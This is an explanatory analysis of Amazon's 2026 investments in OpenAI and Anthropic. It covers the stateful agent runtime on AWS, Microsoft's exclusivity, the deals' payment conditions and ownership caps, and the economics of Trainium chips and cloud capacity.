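In computing, state is the information a system keeps from one step to the next. A language model by itself keeps nothing between requests. Suppose an insurer uses an AI agent to handle a claim for a damaged car. On Monday the agent reads the claim, checks the policy and asks the driver for photographs, which arrive on Thursday. With a stateless service, the insurer's own software has to save Monday's work and send it back to the model with the photographs. The software also has to manage the agent's logins and connect it to the policy database.

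With a stateful service, the cloud company does most of this. The runtime stores the history of the claim and supplies the relevant parts to the model on Thursday. It also tracks the agent's identity, which determines what records the agent may open, and gives the agent tools and a computer to run programs on. The insurer has less software to write, but it may find AWS harder to leave because its agents' memory and permissions are stored there.

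OpenAI and Amazon expected to launch the runtime within a few months. Sorkin asked how long AWS's exclusive rights would last and how much OpenAI would pay Amazon. Jassy and Altman spoke of a long partnership but gave no date or figure.

AWS also became the exclusive third-party cloud distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for companies to build and manage teams of AI agents, though OpenAI can still sell it directly. GeekWire pointed out that Frontier would still run on Microsoft's Azure. But OpenAI listed Frontier among the uses for its Trainium capacity, so some of Frontier's computing may happen on AWS.

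The third product was a set of customized models that OpenAI agreed to help develop for Amazon's own teams, which could adapt them for customer-facing applications, alongside Nova. Tom's Hardware named Alexa as one of these applications, though the companies did not mention it in their announcement. Amazon had already used Claude for some of Alexa's answers, so Alexa could end up using models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon.

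### How Microsoft's rights limited the deal

Microsoft still had a strong position after the October 2025 changes. It owned about 27 percent of OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*. It also had an exclusive license to OpenAI's technology and received a share of OpenAI's revenue, including revenue from partnerships with other cloud companies. Most importantly for Amazon, Azure was the only cloud that could offer OpenAI's stateless application programming interface (API).

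An API lets one program call another. Every model developer's basic product is a stateless API, and AWS sells Claude this way on Bedrock. Microsoft's terms prevented AWS from doing the same with OpenAI's leading models. This largely explains why Amazon and OpenAI promoted a stateful product so heavily. It was useful, and Microsoft's exclusivity appeared to allow it.

The boundary was never very clear. An agent that spends a week on a claim still works by sending prompts to a model and acting on each answer. Amazon could argue that its customers were buying the whole system, including its memory and tools, while Microsoft could argue that they were getting OpenAI's models from another cloud, which the exclusivity was supposed to prevent.

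On the day of the announcement, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the terms of their partnership had not changed, Asianet Newsable reported. They added that collaborations like the one with Amazon "were always contemplated under our agreements". But Microsoft discussed taking legal action over a possible breach of contract, according to Zhang's *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, a Chinese account of Financial Times reporting.

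OpenAI and Microsoft settled the matter in late April 2026 by renegotiating their cloud contract. The new terms ended Microsoft's near-exclusive control and allowed AWS and other clouds to offer OpenAI's models. According to a summary of Amazon's April earnings call by the stock-research site Belcourt, GPT-5.4 was live on Bedrock on 28 April, and Amazon expected to add GPT-5.5 within a couple of weeks. The summary also lists the jointly built runtime, which it describes as a service for managed agents.

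Amazon therefore ended up with more than it had negotiated in February. When it agreed to invest up to $50 billion, it could sell OpenAI's leading models only as part of a larger system. Two months later it could offer them in the same simple form as Claude, so Bedrock customers who only wanted answers from GPT no longer needed a stateful product or an Azure account.

### The conditions on the $35 billion

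Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to investors, gives the terms of the second payment and includes the agreement with several passages redacted. Amazon could buy some or all of the remaining shares at any time before OpenAI went public, at the same price as the first $15 billion of shares, about $688 each. This right was valuable because Amazon could still buy at the February price if OpenAI's value rose.

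Amazon would have to buy all the remaining shares if either of two conditions was met. One was a milestone that Amazon redacted. Amazon would have five business days to pay after OpenAI told it the milestone had been reached.

The other was a US stock market listing. OpenAI had to notify Amazon after filing its S-1 confidentially, and at least six weeks before it expected to list. Amazon had to pay four weeks after the notice or five business days after OpenAI made its S-1 public, whichever came later. On a normal timetable, OpenAI would receive the $35 billion before its shares began to trade. If certain conditions delayed the payment until after the listing, Amazon would receive publicly traded common stock at the February price, even if the shares were trading for less.

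The Information had reported before the announcement that the money might depend on an IPO or on OpenAI achieving AGI. The filing confirms the IPO condition. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was "not doing new deals" that stop when AGI arrives, and GeekWire took this as a sign that the Amazon agreement had no AGI clause. His remark doesn't quite settle the question, because he ruled out a deal that ends with AGI, as part of Microsoft's could, while the reported clause would have had Amazon pay once OpenAI achieved AGI.

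Even if OpenAI reached the milestone or filed for an IPO, Amazon did not have to pay if OpenAI was insolvent, had agreed to sell itself or lacked the necessary regulatory approvals. Amazon redacted two more conditions under the heading "Commercial Agreements" and another about a "Specified Event". The agreement allows up to twelve months after a listing for that event to end, so it must be something that can start and later stop. A lawsuit would fit, and Microsoft had possible grounds for one, but the unredacted text doesn't show whether the event is a lawsuit.

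Any part of the commitment that Amazon had not invested by 31 December 2028 would expire. The commitment would also end immediately if either company validly terminated their joint collaboration agreement, the contract under which AWS and Amazon get services based on OpenAI's models. Amazon would keep any shares it had already bought.

The joint collaboration agreement is separate from the cloud contract under which OpenAI rents computing. Nothing in the unredacted terms makes the $35 billion lapse if only the cloud contract ends, although the redacted commercial conditions may well do so. The collaboration agreement isn't public either, so outsiders can't tell how easily one side could have withdrawn from it.

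If one company broke the equity agreement, the other could ask a court to enforce it. The agreement limited damages to the part of the $35 billion that Amazon had not yet paid, except for fraud or willful misconduct. Amazon signed through a subsidiary, but the parent company guaranteed the payment.

### Amazon pays in full

Amazon completed the $50 billion investment by 31 July 2026, without being forced to. It invested the first $15 billion in the first quarter, another $13.7 billion in the second and the last $21.3 billion after 30 June, according to a 31 July filing reported in PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*.

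OpenAI had not gone public by the end of July, and according to Zhang it had not reached the other milestone either. Amazon used its right to buy early and gave no reason in the filing. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Amazon agreed to pay the full amount only after OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their contract. This is plausible, because the new contract removed the threat of a lawsuit over the partnership and gave AWS more to sell. Amazon also had a financial reason to buy, since OpenAI's valuation had reached about $852 billion, up from the $840 billion implied by the original round, though some of that increase may have been money from additional investors.

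The Financial Times put Amazon's stake at roughly 5 percent, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. That is a little less than the February terms imply. Amazon declined to comment on the size of its holding. If OpenAI goes public, Amazon's preferred shares will convert into common stock. TMTPost's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资* reported that Amazon expects a customary lock-up, a period after the listing when it can't sell its shares.

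### The $200 billion spending plan and Amazon's stock

Earlier in February, Amazon had announced that it expected about $200 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, with AI data centers as the largest item. It had spent $128 billion in 2025, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026), so the plan was a 56 percent increase. In July, Amazon raised the plan to $220 billion. In Amazon's results announcement, Jassy had justified the original plan by citing demand for existing services and new opportunities in "AI, chips, robotics, and low earth orbit satellites".

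When Amazon announced the OpenAI deal, its stock was down about 8 percent since the start of the year, a decline Tom's Hardware connected with investors' concern about the spending. The decline is only a rough guide to what investors thought of the plan, because it covers nearly two months and includes the movement of the wider market.

Sorkin suggested to Jassy that the OpenAI contract might partly answer these worries. Jassy agreed, saying the deal had been "very much in our projections" when Amazon set the $200 billion figure. Hearing that a customer had signed for some of the capacity was reassuring for investors who feared that Amazon was guessing at demand.

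But Jassy's answer also meant that the demand Amazon had already counted on included OpenAI's $100 billion. Part of the case for the $200 billion spending plan therefore depended on a customer that was losing money and in which Amazon was about to invest $50 billion. That investment was separate from the plan, and Amazon completed it in 2026, so the two together came to about $250 billion for the year.

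Amazon's operations did not bring in enough cash to cover this spending. In the first quarter of 2026 they brought in $26.0 billion, while the company spent $44.2 billion on property and equipment and $15 billion on OpenAI shares. Amazon reported that it raised $53.4 billion in long-term debt that quarter and that its total long-term debt rose from $65.6 billion to $119.1 billion.

Sorkin also asked whether the spending would ever level off. Jassy replied that free cash flow had improved after AWS's early years of heavy investment, and that data centers stay useful for 30 to 40 years. That lifespan applies to the buildings but not to the chips, which account for most of the spending.

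## April 2026: the terms of the Anthropic deal

Amazon's April agreement with Anthropic closely resembled its February agreement with OpenAI. In both deals, Amazon paid some money at once and promised more later, and the developer committed to years of spending on AWS and Trainium. The main difference is that Amazon could buy its remaining OpenAI shares whenever it liked, whereas Anthropic decides when to draw most of the money Amazon still has to give it.

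Amazon and Anthropic each announced the deal on 20 April, and Amazon described the financing in its quarterly report at the end of the month. Anthropic attached the financing agreements to the S-1 it filed on 26 October, but blacked out many of the figures.

### What the companies announced

| Announced on 20 April | What was firm | What was left open |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion from Amazon now | All of it | Nothing |
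| Up to $20 billion more | Nothing on the first day | How much capacity Amazon delivers, and whether Anthropic wants the money |
| More than $100 billion of spending on AWS over ten years | A minimum, which the S-1 put at $110 billion | How much Anthropic spends beyond the minimum |
| Up to 5 gigawatts of capacity | A target of nearly 1 gigawatt by the end of 2026 | When the other 4 gigawatts open, if they do |
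| The Claude Platform sold inside AWS | The plan | The launch date |

The companies stated a maximum ("up to") for Amazon's later investment and for the capacity it would provide, but a minimum ("more than") for what Anthropic would pay. A headline that sets "$25 billion" against "$100 billion" therefore compares the most Amazon might invest with the least Anthropic will spend.

### The $110 billion minimum

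Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion on AWS from May 2026 through April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). That averages $11 billion a year, though the payments need not be equal. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. At that rate, $11 billion is about four months of revenue.

Anthropic owes the minimum whether or not it uses the capacity, but *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) noted that Anthropic pays only as Amazon delivers it. Anthropic therefore bears the risk of losing customers, since it still has to pay for a data center that opens on time after they have gone elsewhere. If Amazon opens the data center a year late, Amazon isn't paid for that year and Anthropic goes without the chips.

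Anthropic can exit the deal if Amazon commits a material breach and doesn't fix it, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), which cites the amended S-1 of 10 November. Weak demand for Claude would not be grounds for exit. Anthropic's Microsoft contract also lets it drop certain blocks of capacity that aren't delivered, but AIStockWire mentions no such right in the Amazon contract.

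The commitment covers Graviton and Trainium2 through Trainium4 chips, and Anthropic can also choose to buy later generations as they come out. It will probably need them, because the chips Amazon installs in 2026 are expected to last only five to six years and the contract runs until 2036.

Amazon also took on obligations related to the performance of its chips, as it had with OpenAI. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists financing agreements with AWS among the 33 exhibits, but no contract for computing. The public can therefore read much of how Amazon will fund Anthropic, but not what Anthropic pays per gigawatt or what Amazon owes if its chips underperform.

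### How much capacity the minimum buys

AWS can't be charging Anthropic only $2 billion per gigawatt per year, which is what $100 billion divided by 5 gigawatts and ten years comes to. Epoch AI estimates that the machines cost AWS $8.5 billion per gigawatt per year, more than four times as much.

The $110 billion minimum and the 5 gigawatts of capacity probably describe two different outcomes. At Epoch AI's estimate of $8.5 billion per gigawatt per year, $110 billion pays for about 1.3 gigawatts over the ten years, or for all 5 gigawatts for two years and seven months. Trainium should be cheaper than the chips in that estimate. At the price in OpenAI's contract, roughly $6.25 billion per gigawatt per year, the minimum would cover 5 gigawatts for three and a half years. If Anthropic uses the full 5 gigawatts for most of the decade, it will pay AWS several times the minimum. If its growth stalls,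 it could meet the minimum with between 1 and 2 gigawatts.

The capacity due in 2026 is much better defined than the rest. Anthropic expected a large amount of Trainium2 capacity in the second quarter and Trainium3 capacity later in the year, for a total of nearly 1 gigawatt by the end of December. This counts toward the 5 gigawatts, which Anthropic described as new capacity. Some of the expansion will be in Asia and Europe, to run Claude for customers there.

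The companies gave no public schedule for the other 4 gigawatts. Amazon warned that the timing of Trainium chip deliveries, among other things, might not go as planned. Such warnings are standard in corporate announcements, but this risk is real because part of the order is for Trainium4, which Amazon didn't expect to start delivering until 2027.

### The Claude Platform inside AWS

The April deal added the Claude Platform to AWS. The platform has its own console and more of Anthropic's features than Bedrock offers. Customers keep their existing access controls and monitoring, and pay through AWS.

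A bank whose security staff had spent months approving AWS would have to vet another supplier, sign another contract and manage another set of logins to buy the Claude Platform directly from Anthropic. Buying through AWS would avoid most of that work, which may matter more to a large, cautious company than a small difference in price.

The companies announced no revenue target for this part of the deal. When Anthropic sells through cloud companies, it generally contracts directly with the customer and pays the cloud company a fee, according to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*. The cloud companies' marketplaces bill customers, collect the money and pass it on after taking their fees. Sales through these marketplaces accounted for about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic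 Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). That figure covers all three big clouds, so Amazon's share is smaller. Amazon can earn a fee when a customer buys Claude and can also charge Anthropic for running Claude on Trainium.

The Claude Platform on AWS wasn't ready when the companies announced it. Anthropic updated its announcement the next day to make clear that the platform was "coming soon".

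### How Anthropic can draw the further $20 billion

Amazon tied the $20 billion to "certain commercial milestones" that Amazon itself has to reach. The money becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity to Anthropic, according to its quarterly report (Amazon, 2026). Google, by contrast, can tie some of its funding to Anthropic's revenue.

Anthropic could not draw any money from the facility on the day of the deal. If each gigawatt Amazon delivers unlocked $4 billion (an invented figure), Anthropic could draw all, part or none of that amount once the first gigawatt was running. Amazon would pay in cash and receive Anthropic securities, which would be convertible notes before a listing and common stock afterwards. Anthropic could then use the cash to help pay for the gigawatt.

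Anthropic blacked out the units of capacity behind Amazon's milestones, along with several conversion prices in its financing agreements. US rules let a company leave out contract details that it treats as confidential and that aren't material, meaning important to investors. The conversion prices seem fairly important, because a note that converts at a fixed price well below the market would give Amazon a large profit at the other shareholders' expense, while one that converts at the market price would give it none.

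The facility expires 30 months after Anthropic goes public. Anthropic listed in November 2026, so it has until about May 2029 to draw the money. The listing also changed what Amazon gets for its cash, but it didn't force Amazon to pay everything it still owed, as a listing normally would have under the OpenAI agreement.

Amazon paid the first $5 billion of its investment immediately, and that part can fairly be called separate from the cloud contract. Anthropic can draw on the other $20 billion only as Amazon delivers capacity under the contract, although Amazon's announcement introduced the whole investment with the word "separately". This protects Amazon, because it provides the $20 billion only after delivering machines that Anthropic has to pay for.

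It also makes the deal partly circular. If Anthropic takes everything on offer, Amazon's new investment would equal 23 percent of the $110 billion minimum, compared with 36 percent in the OpenAI deal. Anthropic would still have to raise at least $85 billion from its customers and other investors.

### What the first $5 billion bought

Amazon invested the first $5 billion at a valuation of $350 billion before the new money. Other investors had been offering to buy in at more than $800 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026).

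At a valuation of $350 billion, Anthropic is worth $355 billion after Amazon's $5 billion investment, so Amazon's share is 1.4 percent. At $800 billion, Anthropic would be worth $805 billion after the investment, and Amazon's share would be 0.6 percent. Amazon therefore got more than twice as many shares as it would have at the higher price. If Anthropic was really worth $800 billion, Amazon paid $5 billion for shares worth about $11.3 billion.

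That gain came from the existing shareholders, who now owned a smaller part of the company than they would have if Amazon had paid the full price. Amazon was one of the largest. Fortune (2026) cited estimates that it owned a mid-to-high-teens percentage of the company. If Amazon already owned 15 percent, it bore almost $1 billion of the cost, and its net gain was about $5.4 billion.

Amazon seems to have paid the same price as the investors in Anthropic's February round, although the shares were worth much more by April. Bloomberg took the $350 billion valuation as a sign that Amazon had got better terms than other recent investors, because Anthropic had raised $30 billion in February at a valuation of $380 billion. But the $380 billion appears to include the $30 billion, in which case the February investors also bought in at $350 billion. Amazon's later filing supports this, since it describes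 the April shares as Series G, the name of the February round. This would also explain why Quartz (2026) gave the valuation in the April deal as $380 billion. It would mean that Amazon's $5 billion came on top of $380 billion and bought 1.3 percent of the company, slightly less than the simple calculation gives.

Amazon's gain was unrealized. It held non-voting shares in a private company, so it couldn't sell them on a public market. The $800 billion figure came from offers, and an offer for a limited number of shares doesn't show that a holder as large as Amazon could sell at that price. Anthropic's Series H round in the same quarter was better evidence. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts Backers in Focus as Key Terms Remain Open* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. By that measure, Amazon's April shares had more than doubled in value.

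Anthropic sold Amazon its shares cheaply. It could probably have raised $5 billion from someone else for 0.6 percent of the company, but it gave up another 0.8 percent in return for a package that few investors could offer. Amazon could supply a large number of chips within three months, when Anthropic was short of them, and provide a further $20 billion that Anthropic could draw on as the capacity arrived.

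The $6.3 billion discount equals about 6 percent of the minimum that Anthropic agreed to spend on AWS. The trade was good for Anthropic if Amazon's computing was at least that much better than the next best offer, because it was cheaper or came sooner. Outsiders can't check this without the contract prices.

### The second $5 billion

By 30 June 2026 Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic: $8 billion in notes from 2023 to 2025, $5 billion in April 2026 and $5 billion in the Series H round. Amazon disclosed the Series H investment in its second-quarter report. In its previous report, from the end of April, it mentioned only the April investment, so it must have made the Series H investment in May or June.

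The April agreement also gave Amazon an option to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic's later funding rounds. Any amount it invested this way would reduce the $20 billion facility. Amazon used the whole option in Series H and reported that $15 billion of the facility was left, which is the most Anthropic can still draw. The second $5 billion was therefore part of the $25 billion announced in April, and it came through this option rather than a draw triggered by milestones.

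Amazon paid much more for these shares. At a $965 billion valuation, $5 billion buys about half a percent of Anthropic, compared with 1.3 or 1.4 percent in April.

Amazon may have wanted to limit the dilution of its stake. If the $965 billion includes the $65 billion that Anthropic raised, the new shares made up 6.7 percent of the company. An investor who had owned 15 percent would have dropped to 14.0 percent by buying nothing, or to 14.5 percent by investing $5 billion. Amazon may also have wanted to choose the timing, since only Anthropic can start a draw on the facility and it might have waited until its shares cost more. Anthropic got $5 billion in cash immediately, without waiting for more chips, in place of $5 billion that it might have drawn later.

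### The 12 percent cap

Rijo also reported that the contracts cap Amazon's stake in Anthropic at 12 percent. Yet in November Anthropic projected that Amazon would own 14.7 percent of its capital stock after the IPO. Both figures can be right only if the cap covers only some of Amazon's shares, or if the companies calculate the percentage differently.

The cap most likely limits how many new shares Amazon can acquire under the financing agreement. Google's agreement with Anthropic has a similar limit. Google planned to buy about $10 billion of shares at the IPO, but if this would have taken it over an agreed ownership threshold, it would have received fewer shares and put the rest of the money into a note. The clause reduces the new purchase but doesn't make Google sell shares it already holds. A similar cap would let Amazon keep a 14.7 percent stake, most of which comes from money it invested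 when Anthropic was worth far less.

The difference could also come from how the companies count Amazon's stake. At the end of March, more than half of Amazon's investment in Anthropic, by value, was still in convertible notes, so Amazon could have owned less than 12 percent of the shares in the spring and more than 12 percent once the notes converted to stock. Or the cap may be a percentage of a larger total that includes shares Anthropic has promised but not yet issued, for instance to employees. Amazon's 14.7 percent would shrink to 12 percent if those shares added about 22 percent to the total.

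Because Amazon's shares are non-voting, Anthropic hardly needs the cap to stop Amazon from outvoting other shareholders. But the shares generally gain votes when Amazon sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so the cap also limits how many votes such a buyer could get.

The cap could also affect the $15 billion that Anthropic hasn't drawn. Now that Anthropic is listed, Amazon is supposed to receive common stock for any further money. If the cap limits new shares, Amazon has no room for them at 14.7 percent. It would have to sell some stock first, wait for Anthropic to issue enough shares to others, or take a note, as Google can. At the Series H valuation, $15 billion would add only about 1.5 percentage points to Amazon's stake, but the money may be harder for Anthropic to draw now than it would have been before the IPO.

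## Why Amazon backed Anthropic again

Amazon never said outright why it was putting more money into Anthropic. In the announcement, Jassy spoke only about chips, saying that Trainium offered "high performance at significantly lower cost" and that Anthropic's ten-year commitment reflected the two companies' progress on it. The announcement gave the size of the investment but no financial case for it.

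Others suggested different motives. The News, a Pakistani newspaper, pointed to Amazon's struggle to attract attention to its own models. Bloomberg Law wrote that the deal strengthened Amazon's ties to Anthropic in an increasingly competitive AI race. *Amazon, Alphabet profit from Anthropic’s IPO* (Liyanage, 2026) argued that Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent, might gain more from a listing than the people who bought shares in it, because the two companies had both stakes in Anthropic and cloud revenue from it.

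Amazon can earn from Anthropic in four ways. It rents computing capacity to Anthropic, uses its own chips where it would otherwise have to buy Nvidia's, collects fees on Claude sold through AWS, and owns part of the company.

### Rent

Anthropic's minimum commitment of $110 billion over ten years averages $11 billion a year. AWS's run-rate revenue was $142 billion at the end of 2025, so this one customer's average yearly commitment equals nearly 8 percent of it.

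AWS kept about 39 cents of each dollar of sales as operating income in the third quarter of 2026. At that margin, the minimum would give Amazon about $43 billion of operating income over the ten years. A customer this large probably pays less than the usual price, but even half the margin would give $21 billion. Amazon would earn this on top of the shares it gets for its investment.

The contract also makes it less likely that Amazon will build data centers without enough customers to use them. Jassy wrote in his April letter to shareholders that Amazon was not spending about $200 billion in 2026 "on a hunch", because customers had already committed to a substantial portion of the AWS capacity this money would fund. He named OpenAI's contract and mentioned others that were "completed (and unannounced), or deep in process". Anthropic's contract, which the companies announced the same month,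 was very likely one of these.

Jassy also expects AI customers to buy more of AWS's ordinary services. According to Millward, he said on Amazon's October earnings call that these customers keep their data on AWS, run models close to it and then need more storage, networking and general-purpose computing. Jassy has an interest in this being true, but Anthropic's order supports it. Besides Trainium, Anthropic committed to use tens of millions of Graviton cores, the processing units inside Amazon's general-purpose chips.

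### Trainium in place of Nvidia

Jassy made an economic case for Amazon's chips in his April letter. The chip business includes Trainium, Graviton and Nitro, which handles networking for AWS's servers. It had run-rate revenue of more than $20 billion and was at least doubling every year, according to Amazon's summary of the letter. Jassy estimated that the figure would be about $50 billion if the business were a separate company and sold the year's chips to AWS and other buyers.

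The $50 billion figure is higher largely because a chipmaker records the full price when it sells a chip, while Amazon rents its chips out and records the income over several years. But the figure is hypothetical, and AWS would be the main buyer, so Amazon would be setting the price it charged itself.

The savings matter more to the Anthropic deal. Epoch AI estimates that computer hardware costs $30 billion per gigawatt. If Trainium does the same work for 30 percent less, the low end of the range Jassy gave CNBC in February, Amazon would save roughly $9 billion per gigawatt, or $45 billion on Anthropic's full 5 gigawatts. That is nearly twice the $25 billion Amazon might invest under the April deal. Amazon would not keep all of the savings, because it uses low prices to attract customers to Trainium.

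Amazon needs such large customers to reach the savings Jassy forecast. At $9 billion saved per gigawatt, it would have to install about 2.2 gigawatts of Trainium a year to save $20 billion, the low end of his forecast of tens of billions. AWS added 3.9 gigawatts of power capacity for all purposes in 2025 and expected to double its total by the end of 2027, so Amazon can meet the forecast only if Trainium becomes a large part of what AWS builds. Anthropic and OpenAI have together signed up for as much as 7 gigawatts of Trainium.

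Demand for the newer chips looked strong in April. Jassy wrote that Trainium3 gave 30 to 40 percent more performance for the money than Trainium2 and was nearly fully subscribed. Customers had also reserved a significant part of Trainium4, about 18 months before it would be widely available. But OpenAI had ordered both chips in February, as part of a deal in which Amazon would invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, so some of these reservations are weak evidence of what customers would choose without an investment from Amazon.

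Jassy compared Trainium with Graviton. He wrote that virtually all general-purpose computing ran on Intel chips until Amazon introduced Graviton in 2018, and that 98 percent of EC2's thousand largest customers now use it. Trainium will probably be harder for customers to adopt, because fast AI code written for Nvidia chips needs much more work to run on a new processor than ordinary programs, which usually need little.

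Amazon has since become more ambitious about its chips. In April, Jassy called it "quite possible" that Amazon would one day sell them to other companies. By October, he intended to offer Trainium outside AWS by the end of 2027, according to Bao's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, a Chinese account of the earnings call. Amazon would find it much harder to sell a chip that only its own researchers had used.

### Fees on Claude

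Cloud companies' marketplaces brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023, EconoTimes reported. That comes to about $7.8 billion across Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

Amazon's fee on those sales is probably small compared with the rent. If, to use invented figures, half of the sales went through AWS and Amazon kept a tenth of that half, it would have earned about $390 million in six months. The minimum commitment averages $5.5 billion every six months.

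Anthropic's direct sales also seem to be growing faster than its sales through cloud marketplaces. The marketplaces accounted for about 44 percent of sales in the first nine months of the year, which implies about 40 percent in the third quarter alone.

Offering Claude earns AWS fees and also keeps customers who might otherwise leave. Lyft, the ride-hailing company, runs its customer-service assistant on Claude through Bedrock. Amazon says the assistant cut the average time to resolve a request by 87 percent. If Claude had been available only from Google, Lyft might have moved this work there, along with the customer records the assistant needs.

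### The stake

By the end of March 2026, Amazon's $8 billion investment in Anthropic was worth more than $70 billion, according to The Next Web's *Amazon’s best quarter in years*. Amazon didn't cite this gain as a reason to invest again, but it probably played a part.

A stake that large gave Amazon a reason to keep Anthropic supplied with computing power. If a shortage had driven customers away and lowered Anthropic's value by a tenth, Amazon would have lost $7 billion on paper, more than the $5 billion it invested in April.

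Zinner reported that Amazon still holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans that should have turned into shares but didn't, because the shares would have taken Amazon over its 12 percent cap. Amazon can waive the cap. A waiver might explain why Anthropic projected in November that Amazon would own 14.7 percent after the listing.

### The case for backing two rivals

Jassy doesn't expect one AI developer to win. He said in October that within two or three years, six to eight models might each be able to do at least 95 percent of the work customers need. Many customers would use several models in the same application. An insurer, for example, might sort incoming claims with a cheap model and send only the disputed ones to Claude.

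If Jassy is right, AWS can do well by selling every good model, whichever is ahead at the time. Amazon reported that in the third quarter of 2026 Bedrock added new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, along with Kimi K3 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI and Grok 4.7 from SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business.

Jassy supported his prediction with the example of TensorFlow, Google's software for building AI models. People expected it to dominate, he said, but its competitor PyTorch is now much bigger. The example shows that an early leader can lose, but it is poor evidence that a market will stay divided among six or eight products. A single new leader could replace Claude and GPT, just as PyTorch overtook TensorFlow.

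The many-models argument is also a weaker explanation for the investments than it first appears, because Amazon needs only a sales agreement, not a stake in the developer, to offer a model on Bedrock. By investing, Amazon got each developer to commit to running a large part of its work on Trainium. That commitment is a better explanation for spending up to $75 billion on the two companies.

Backing both Anthropic and OpenAI also protects Amazon against choosing the wrong one. If OpenAI takes customers from Anthropic, Amazon's Anthropic stake loses value, but its OpenAI stake should rise and AWS can rent more chips to OpenAI. Amazon isn't protected if companies spend less on AI overall. Anthropic and OpenAI have together committed at least $248 billion to AWS, equal to about 43 percent of the $578 billion backlog Amazon reported at the end of September.

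### What Amazon does not control

Critics can fairly object that Amazon now depends on two developers it doesn't control. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic can elect a majority of Anthropic's directors, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The seven co-founders own a company that holds 50.1 percent of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, so Amazon could not outvote them even if all its shares carried votes.

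Anthropic also designs its systems so it can move between suppliers. It runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and manages them as "a single, fungible pool", Rijo reported. If Trainium falls behind, Anthropic can shift its next workload elsewhere, as long as it pays Amazon the minimum.

Amazon relies on its contract with Anthropic rather than on control of the company. The contract protects Amazon's income for ten years if Anthropic can pay, but it can't make Anthropic's engineers keep improving Trainium or make Anthropic give AWS new models before other clouds. Amazon has some influence because Anthropic still needs more chips than it can get, but it will have less if computing capacity becomes plentiful.

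Amazon also can't use Claude to draw customers away from Google or Microsoft, because both sell it too. Anthropic advertised this in its announcement of the April deal, calling Claude the only frontier model on all three of the largest clouds.

Offering Claude therefore mainly helps AWS keep customers. It attracts few new ones, but AWS could lose many without it. Jassy also writes in his letter that customers want to run AI near their existing applications and data, and that more of these are on AWS than anywhere else. If he is right, customers who can get the same model on three clouds will usually choose the cloud they already use, which benefits AWS as the largest.

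Amazon also gains when Google or Microsoft sells Claude, because those sales raise Anthropic's value and help it pay its AWS bill. An exclusive deal would have brought AWS more of Claude's customers but left Anthropic with fewer customers overall and less money to pay for 5 gigawatts of computing capacity.

### Why Anthropic needed the capacity

By the day of the deal, Anthropic's run-rate revenue had more than tripled in under four months. To have the capacity it needed that April, Anthropic would have had to order much of it in early 2024, when it was a far smaller company, because large data centers take so long to build.

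Anthropic did not expect so much demand for Claude Code, its programming tool, and Cowork, its tool for other office work, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*.

The shortage hurt people on the paid Pro, Max and Team plans as well as the free one, and Anthropic blamed the growth in consumer use in particular. It didn't mention the large businesses that pay by usage and bring in most of its revenue, and it may have been giving them priority.

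The first of Amazon's new capacity was due within three months, but it did not end the shortage. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026, about half of its computing and infrastructure bill for that quarter. The purchases helped turn a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion.

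### Anthropic's other suppliers

Amazon's contract is one of several of similar size. The table uses figures from Anthropic's S-1 and its November amendment, as Zinner and Sean reported them.

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Runs until | Average per year | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | $11.0 billion | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
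| Google Cloud | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | $16.5 billion | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Mid-2033 | $6.7 billion | After a serious breach, or for capacity Microsoft hasn't delivered |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | About $37 billion at full capacity | On 90 days' notice, starting in early 2027 |

Anthropic calls AWS its primary training and cloud provider, but it has promised Google 50% more per year than Amazon. SpaceXAI could receive more than three times Amazon's minimum, although Anthropic can easily leave that deal. In May, the SpaceX deal was worth $1.25 billion a month and up to $45 billion in total, according to InterCapital. By October, it had grown to $3.1 billion a month at full capacity.

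Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for more of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, to be delivered from 2028 to 2031. It leaves this estimate out of its table of commitments, which totaled $895.4 billion in November. Amazon's minimum is about 12 percent of that total.

Google has also committed more money to Anthropic than Amazon has, up to $40 billion, with part of it depending on Anthropic's performance. Google bought about $10 billion of shares under an agreement signed in March 2026, a month before Amazon's. Accounts of the S-1 differ on how much more Google may provide. Rijo counts $30 billion that Google can tie to revenue targets, while Zinner counts $20 billion of further financing. The difference may be Google's option to buy up to $10 billion of shares at the IPO, since any shares it buys that way reduce the financing.

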